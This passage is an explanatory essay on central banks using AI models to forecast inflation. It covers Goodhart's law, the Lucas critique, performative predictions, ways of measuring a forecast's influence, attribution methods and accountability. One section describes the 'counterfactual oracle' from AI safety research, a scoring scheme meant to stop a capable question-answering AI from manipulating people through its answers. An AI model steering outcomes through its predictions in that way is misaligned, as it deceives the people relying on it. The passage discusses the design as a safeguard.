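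Accurate recall still helps in a live forecast, because a forecaster starts from the recent past. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that models' forecasts differed from the market's mainly when the models recalled nearby facts incorrectly but with high confidence, and that missing knowledge did less damage. A central bank could reduce this problem by supplying recent data instead of relying on the model's memory.

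Live tests also go out of date quickly. The models in the 2026 test came out in 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. Eliseev and Seleznev note that the ten leading models on one popular ranking are rarely more than two months old. By the time a bank has enough quarterly figures to judge a model in a live test, it will probably want to use a different one.

### How acting on a model changes the pattern it learned

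A model with a valid record on past data can still fail once a central bank acts on its predictions. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers use it to control the economy, which became known as Goodhart's law. The following year, the economist Robert Lucas argued that people base their decisions partly on how they expect policymakers to behave. Relationships in past data therefore depend on past policy and may not hold under a new one. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

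Take a model that learned from years in which the central bank ignored wages. In those years, each point of wage growth above 3% added half a point to inflation:

inflation = 2 + 0.5 × (wage growth − 3)

Wages now grow by 7%, and the model forecasts 4% inflation. The bank starts to act on the forecast and, as in earlier examples, offsets 80% of the gap between the forecast and its 2% target, so inflation is 2.4%. If the bank always responds like this, each extra point of wage growth will come with only 0.1 points of extra inflation. The link between wage growth and inflation will nearly disappear because the bank acts on it, as Goodhart's law predicts.

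By Lucas's argument, firms may change their behaviour too. They passed on half of the extra wage growth when they expected the bank to tolerate higher prices, but they may pass on only 30% once they expect it to respond. Without any action by the bank, 7% wage growth would then lead to inflation of 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2%. But the model still forecasts 4%, so the bank still lowers inflation by 1.6 points. This leaves inflation at 1.6%, below the target, even though the model would have scored perfectly on the earlier years.

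This problem is more serious the more the model changes policy. If a committee replaces one respected forecast with a slightly better one and otherwise acts as before, firms have little reason to change their behavior. The problem is greater if the model leads the committee to react to something it used to ignore, such as wages in the example.

A change of this kind is also hard to distinguish from a lack of relevant data. According to *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), forecasting methods that drew on a longer history did better in the 2021 inflation surge than those anchored to the Great Moderation, the calm decades that began in the mid-1980s. One explanation, based on the Lucas critique, is that central banks responded more firmly to inflation in those decades, which may have weakened inflation's links with wages and other costs. A simpler explanation is that the longer history contained more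 examples of high inflation.

### Why retraining is only a partial repair

The obvious response is to retrain the model on data from after the bank began to use it. In the example, firms add 0.3 points of inflation for each extra point of wage growth and the bank removes 0.4, so the new data show

inflation = 2 − 0.1 × (wage growth − 3)

The retrained model therefore predicts that faster wage growth will lower inflation. This is accurate as long as the bank keeps responding as it did. But when wages next grow by 7%, the model will forecast 1.6%. A committee that takes this at face value will loosen policy, and inflation will be

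3.2 + 0.8 × (2 − 1.6) = 3.5%

Acting on the new forecast changes the pattern again, and the results of further retraining may settle too slowly to help. The bank would also have to train on old and new years together to have enough data, and the resulting estimate might not describe either period.

More data of the same kind wouldn't show what happens when wages surge and the bank does nothing, because the bank responded every time. To work that out, staff would need a separate estimate of how much the bank had lowered inflation through interest rates. They could then add the 1.6 points back to the actual 1.6% to get 3.2%, and use that figure to calculate the new link between wages and prices.

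Carriero and colleagues included sudden changes of pattern in MACROCAST's artificial training data. This may help the model adapt after such a change, but it doesn't enable the model to predict that a particular decision by the central bank will cause one.

### Why the problem grows with the horizon

Supporters of AI forecasting can reply that policy has too little time to affect the inflation that a nowcast estimates. If the effect in the earlier British estimates (prices 0.3% lower a year after a one-point rise in interest rates) builds up evenly, a quarter-point rise lowers prices by only about 0.006% after a month and 0.02% after three. The Cleveland Fed's typical error in the live test was 0.10 percentage points, about five times the three-month effect.

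The reply no longer holds for a forecast two years ahead, because the bank has time to raise its rate by several points, as the Bank of England did after 2021, and firms have time to change how they set prices and wages. The effect can then be as large as an ordinary forecast error.

The forecast horizon also determines how quickly a bank can find out whether a backtest was misleading. A monthly nowcast produces twelve results a year. A bank that makes a two-year forecast every quarter has only about twelve results after five years, and the forecast periods overlap so much that one large shock could affect most of them.

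A bank could expose look-ahead bias by running a new model in the background before anyone acts on its forecasts. But the forecasts would have no influence during the trial, so the results couldn't show whether the model would stay accurate once the committee relied on it. The Czech National Bank's live GDP nowcasts largely avoid both problems, but no AI model appears to have a comparable record for inflation two years ahead.

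## How to measure a forecast's influence, and who answers for it

A trial in which nobody acts on a model's forecasts can show how accurate they are, but not how much they would change the economy. To measure that influence, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if people had received a different forecast, or none.

An accurate forecast may have no influence. Public schools in Wisconsin used risk scores as an early warning that pupils might need help. If the system had worked, these pupils would have received help and done better than predicted, making the warnings self-defeating. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Prediction* reports that Perdomo and colleagues found the scores were very accurate but had no effect on outcomes. Accurate predictions can also do harm, for example if doctors stop treating patients who are predicted to do badly. Van Amsterdam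 (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, therefore recommends judging medical models by their effect on treatment and patients' health as well as by their accuracy.

### Market prices and secret forecasts

Traders react within minutes, so economists can measure how far bond yields move in the half-hour around a forecast's release, as Nakamura and Steinsson did for rate announcements. Economists then compare this movement with the gap between the published number and what traders expected.

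The method works best when the forecast is published on its own. Central banks often publish forecasts together with a rate decision and a statement, which makes it hard to tell which of them moved market prices. The method also measures only how traders react. Suppose a surprisingly high inflation forecast raises two-year yields by 0.05 percentage points. If this has the same effect as an equal surprise in Bank Rate, the British estimates given earlier imply that prices will be about 0.015% lower a year later, which is too small a change to detect in inflation data.

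Researchers can also compare forecasts that the public saw with forecasts that it didn't. The Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' projections at once but keeps its staff's forecasts secret for five years. Both draw on much the same news, so a researcher could estimate

change in private forecast = constant + *a* × (published forecast − old private forecast) + *b* × (secret forecast − old private forecast)

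If *a* is positive, private forecasters move towards the published number even after the researcher allows for the news in the secret forecast. This controls for shared news better than a single data surprise does. But policymakers know more than the staff about their own intentions, so forecasters may be reacting to what the projections reveal about policy. The secret forecast also has influence, because policymakers read it before they vote. Researchers also wait a long time for the data. The staff's forecasts from 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised rates rapidly, are still secret.

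### What records of past forecasts can reveal

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that ordinary records of data, predictions and outcomes are generally not enough to estimate a forecast's influence if the forecaster always makes the same forecast from the same data.

Suppose that a bank's model always forecasts inflation of 1 + 0.5 × wage growth, and that the forecast always comes true. Two explanations fit these records equally well:

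- The forecast has no influence, and inflation = 1 + 0.5 × wage growth.
- Each point of forecast inflation adds half a point to actual inflation, and inflation = 0.5 + 0.25 × wage growth + 0.5 × forecast.

If wages grow by 4%, the forecast is 3% and both explanations give inflation of 3%. Collecting more years of the same data wouldn't help tell them apart. But if the bank randomly added 0.2 points to its forecast and published 3.2%, inflation would stay at 3.0% under the first explanation and rise to 3.1% under the second.

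Random variation is one of three conditions under which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that records can reveal a forecast's influence. Another is a forecasting rule that is more complicated than the direct effect of its inputs on the outcome. If the forecast rises ever faster as wage growth increases, while the direct effect of wage growth on inflation is linear, any curve in the relationship between wage growth and inflation must come from the forecast.

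Records can also be enough to measure a forecast's influence if forecasts change in steps. A bank that rounds to one decimal place publishes 2.9% when its model gives 2.94%, and 3.0% when the model gives 2.96%. The economy is almost the same in both cases, so a jump in inflation between them would come from the published number. But without random variation, researchers must assume that the forecast and the other causes of inflation act separately, and they can't fully check this with the same records.

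The three researchers tested their results on 200,000 records based on American census data, adding an invented effect of predictions on outcomes. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from both the data and the first model's predictions. When the first model followed a fixed linear rule, including its predictions made the second model worse at predicting outcomes under a new forecaster. When the predictions contained even a little random noise, followed a more complicated rule or came in discrete steps, the second model did about as well as one trained directly on the new forecaster's data.

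Central banks have far fewer records. Suppose each percentage point of forecast inflation adds half a point to actual inflation, and other causes typically move inflation by one point. The table shows how many forecasts a bank would need for its estimate of the effect to be twice the standard error.

| Typical size of the random change | Forecasts needed | Years at four forecasts a year |
|---|---|---|
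| 0.1 points | 1,600 | 400 |
| 0.25 points | 256 | 64 |
| 0.5 points | 64 | 16 |

Traders' reactions are much easier to measure. If a forecast that is 0.1 points higher raises two-year yields by 0.02 points, and other news typically moves yields by 0.03 points in the half-hour around a release, randomly raising or lowering the forecast by 0.1 points would reveal the effect after about nine releases.

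The theory also assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else, but firms react to each other's prices. A central bank that adds random noise to its forecasts would also be publishing numbers it doesn't believe, which would be hard to justify to the public.

### Withholding forecasts at random

A bank could avoid publishing false numbers by publishing nothing on randomly chosen occasions. This idea comes from research on AI safety. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, wanted to prevent a very capable AI that answers questions from manipulating people through its answers. They proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which works as follows:

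1. The AI gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will read it.
2. If people read the answer, the AI's score is zero whatever happens.
3. If nobody reads the answer, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The AI is scored only when nobody reads its forecast, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it. This removes the reward for steering the outcome.

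Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. For that company, the only prediction that would have been correct once people read it was 10.5, the self-consistent forecast. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for the ones that people read.

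A central bank could use the same method to separate accuracy from influence. In the earlier self-defeating example, the staff correctly forecast 4% inflation if the bank did nothing, and the bank's response brought it down to 2.4%. If the committee had not seen the forecast and had done nothing, inflation would have reached 4%, showing that the forecast was accurate. The difference of 1.6 points between the two outcomes would measure the forecast's influence. But the public would have had to live with the extra inflation.

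The method is also slow. With eight policy meetings a year and one forecast in ten withheld, a bank would need more than 37 years to collect 30 scored cases. Even then, if forecasts typically miss by one point, the bank could reliably detect a difference between the average errors of withheld and published forecasts only if it were about 0.4 points or more. Withholding half of the forecasts would produce 30 cases in seven and a half years, but the bank would lose the use of those forecasts.

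*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version of withholding in which people read every answer, but the AI works out each one as if nobody will read it. A bank would then lose no forecasts, but it would have to rely on the AI's assumptions about how the economy would behave without them, which is what the bank wanted to measure.

A committee that didn't receive the AI's forecast would probably ask its staff for another one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, because an AI that anticipates the second forecast will predict what happens when people read that one instead. This may be the right comparison for a bank that wants to know what its AI model adds to its other forecasts, but it doesn't show what would happen with no forecast at all.

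### Regional forecasts and the case for a lottery

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a bank can withhold forecasts on many questions at once. It could withhold them for twelve regions, but the same shocks would affect all of them. If the correlation between the errors of any two regions were 0.8, the twelve forecasts would contain as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and the bank would still need about 31 years to collect the equivalent of 30 independent cases. Forecasts for unrelated prices, such as rents and air fares, would help more. If the correlation between their errors were 0.2, the bank would need ten years.

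The bank would do much better to publish forecasts for some regions and withhold them for others in the same quarter. National shocks would affect both groups, so comparing the groups would largely cancel them out. If the bank published forecasts for six of twelve regions, chosen at random each quarter, it could detect an average effect of about 0.12 points after five years, assuming the quarters were independent.

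This design measures only how firms and households respond to regional forecasts. All regions share one policy rate, so the design can't measure how a forecast affects inflation through the committee. Firms in a region without a forecast could also read the national forecast or a neighboring region's, which would make the measured effect too small.

A central bank that withheld forecasts at random would face suspicion that it was hiding bad news. It could answer this by announcing the lottery in advance, having an outside body make the draw and hold the withheld forecasts, and publishing them once the outcomes were known. Traders would then have less reason to interpret a missing forecast. Withholding forecasts from the public is easier to defend than withholding them from the committee, which would have to set interest rates with less information than the bank had. Economists also disagree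 about whether publishing forecasts does more good than harm, so the bank wouldn't knowingly be denying people a benefit. If it had already decided to publish fewer forecasts, it could choose at random which ones to drop and gain evidence with little extra work.

### What attribution methods tell a committee

A committee that wants to know why a model forecasts high inflation can use an attribution method, which divides the forecast among the model's indicators. Shapley values, the method used at the Czech National Bank, average each indicator's contribution over every order in which the model could receive the data. Suppose a model has only two indicators, wages and import prices, and the method replaces missing data with typical past values.

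| Data the model receives | Inflation forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither indicator | 2.0% |
| Wages only | 2.6% |
| Import prices only | 2.4% |
| Both | 4.0% |

Wages add 0.6 points if they come first and 1.6 points if they come second, so their contribution is the average, 1.1 points. Import prices add 0.4 or 1.4 points, for an average of 0.9. The contributions add up to the 2 points by which the forecast exceeds 2%.

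These numbers help the staff check a model. If most of a high forecast came from an indicator with an obvious data error, the staff would know to correct the error. But the numbers are easy to misread. If wage growth returned to its typical level, the forecast would fall by about 1.6 points, not 1.1, because high wages matter more in this model when import prices are also high. When two indicators usually move together, a model can use either of them, and small differences in training may determine which one the forecast is attributed to.

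Attribution also describes the model, not the economy. BISTRO forecasts higher inflation when the policy rate is higher, so an attribution method would correctly show that a high rate had raised the forecast. A committee that mistook this for the rate's effect on actual inflation would cut its rate to reduce inflation.

Feedback makes interpretation even harder. The forest that Arce and colleagues describe relies partly on firms' expectations of their own selling prices. If firms base those expectations partly on the ECB's published projections, some of the influence that the model attributes to firms comes from the ECB's own earlier forecasts. No attribution method can detect this, because the influence occurs before the data reach the model.

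Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, propose a further standard called "explainability-in-context". They study tools such as COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that because these tools may affect reoffending, developers and users should explain how a tool affects the people and institutions around it, as well as how it calculates a score. To meet this standard, a central bank would have to say who receives a forecast, what they are likely to do with it and how that could change inflation.

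### Who answers for the outcome

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) explain why people rarely have to answer for self-fulfilling predictions. In their example, a software bug makes a police force's predictions of high-crime areas essentially random. One captain sends more officers to those areas. The officers record more crime there, so the predictions look accurate. Another captain doesn't change the number of officers, sees that the predictions are wrong and looks for the fault. The first captain gets no sign of her error, and a careful check of past accuracy would only make her more confident.

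If someone asked who caused the extra recorded crime, the forecaster could reply that she only made a prediction, and the captain that she only acted on it. King and Mertens think both could be sincere. They suggest comparing the results with those of a control group in which nobody uses the predictions, but accept that people who need a forecast often can't wait for such a study.

They leave finance and economics aside because economists already take such feedback into account. A rate-setting committee can't plausibly claim it didn't know that its forecasts affect inflation. If it publishes a low inflation forecast to lower expectations, it is making policy and should answer for the result. Responsibility is harder to assign when staff run a model from an outside company, other staff adjust the output, and the committee sees only a summary.

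In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, an article for a political science blog, Elisa Mustacchi (2026) argues that AI can shape a decision without making it, by influencing which trends and risks policymakers consider. A committee may remain formally responsible while nobody can explain how it reached its assessment. This matters particularly for central banks because they are independent of elected governments and must justify that independence by explaining their actions. The ECB, for example, answers mainly to the European Parliament.

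Central banks usually respond that people remain in charge. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), based on the think tank's discussions with central banks, calls human oversight "the anchor". Mustacchi replies that oversight means little unless the people involved can understand, question and reject what the system produces. She wants banks to be able to reconstruct what the AI produced, who reviewed it, which limitations they found, whether anyone overrode it and who took responsibility for using it, but she doesn't ask them to publish every model.

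In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that performative predictions, which change the outcomes they predict, create new responsibilities for developers, deploying organisations, regulators and policymakers. They say that researchers on fairness in AI have paid much attention to bias and discrimination but little to these predictions.

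### What central banks' own rules require

Many central banks had no AI policy when the BIS's network of statisticians surveyed them in 2024. According to the BIS's *Governance and implementation of AI in central banks*, 30% had an internal policy and 5% a public one, while 33% were writing one and 32% had none. The policies commonly cover terms of use, privacy and explainability, and the banks regularly check outputs for accuracy and reliability. Three-quarters restricted the use of AI tools. Individual departments ran about two-thirds of AI projects, which makes it harder to oversee them all. More banks have probably adopted policies since then.

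*Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, a BIS report written by a group of risk managers from central banks in the Americas, gives more detailed advice. According to a summary by the research library Altiorem, its ten recommended actions include setting up an AI committee, keeping an inventory of the bank's AI tools, assessing their risks, monitoring them regularly and reporting incidents. The report warns that some AI tools give different answers to similar questions, that authoritative-looking output can make staff less careful, and that a model that updates itself can produce results its designers never intended.

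Its classification of AI risks doesn't include the risk that a forecast changes its own outcome, so a bank could follow all its AI rules without ever asking how its model's forecasts affect inflation. Central banks seem to worry more about data privacy and cyber security, which they ranked as their main concerns about AI in the 2024 BIS survey.

Supervisors already require more of commercial banks. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* lists standards from Britain, the United States and elsewhere that cover documentation, validation, monitoring and independent review of models. A central bank could apply them to its own forecasting models, although they too mainly concern whether a model works as intended.

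### The view that committees have never fully explained their forecasts

Some of these demands may be stricter than any central banks have met before. Mustacchi grants that central banks have always relied on models, but they have also relied on judgment. Federal Reserve staff adjust their forecasts by hand, and the Bank of England's earlier fan charts depended heavily on committee members' views of the risks. No one can recover exactly why an economist added 0.3 points to a forecast in 2005, but staff who have kept a forest and its data can rerun it, get the same forecast and test what happens when they change an indicator.

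The BIS's *Managing explanations* (2025) says that deep learning and language models are often difficult to explain. A strict ban on models that nobody can fully explain could exclude accurate ones while leaving equally obscure human judgment untouched, which is a good argument against it. But a committee can ask an economist to defend an adjustment and give less weight to someone who repeatedly can't. It can't hold a model responsible in the same way, and if an outside company runs the model, the version behind a past decision may no longer exist.

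The argument therefore doesn't count against the kind of record Mustacchi wants. Such a record doesn't require a complete explanation of the model, and a bank could keep the same kind for its staff's judgment. If the staff lowered a model's forecast from 3.4% to 3.0%, they would note who made the decision and why. Years later, the bank could check whether such adjustments had helped.

### Archives, assumptions, independent models and notice of changes

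Most of these methods depend on dated archives. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues stress that nobody can estimate the effect of unrecorded predictions. The ECB could compare its forest with the official projections for 2025 because it had kept the forecasts from each date. An archive for measuring influence should also contain the unrounded forecast, the model version, the data and a list of who saw the forecast and when. The ECB updates its forest several times a quarter, so such an archive would soon contain many forecasts that policymakers or staff saw but the public didn't.

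The evidence for stating policy assumptions is also strong. Faust and Wright showed that an evaluator who ignores them can mistake a change in interest rates for a forecasting error. In August 2021 the Bank of England published the path it assumed for Bank Rate, so its staff could later work out how much of the inflation error came from that assumption. A bank that uses an AI model should record the interest-rate path the model implies, even if it doesn't publish it.

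The case for using several models is weaker. *Performative Power in Science* argues that forecasters with uniform views gain more power than their expertise justifies, which is a reason to let policymakers see disagreement. But models that learn from the same statistics may disagree little. If two models each have a typical error of one point and the correlation between their errors is 0.9, averaging them lowers the typical error only to 0.97 points. With a correlation of 0.2, it falls to 0.77. A bank should therefore measure how often its models are wrong together before it treats their agreement as confirmation. Variety also isn't always stabilising, since a mixture of models made bubbles harder to predict in the experiment by Saxena and colleagues.

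Little direct evidence exists on disclosing model changes, but it would take little effort and could help measure a forecast's influence. In the earlier example, a retrained model raised the published inflation forecast from 2.0% to 2.6%. If the old model would have given 2.1% with the new data, 0.1 points of the revision come from news about the economy and 0.5 from the change of model. If private forecasters also respond to the 0.5 points, they are following the bank's number and not just the same news.

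Private forecasters might have a good reason to follow a central bank's new model, since it may be better. Banks also tend to change their models after large errors, when private forecasters are revising their own methods. A bank could reduce this problem by fixing the dates of model changes in advance and running the old model alongside the new one for a year or two.
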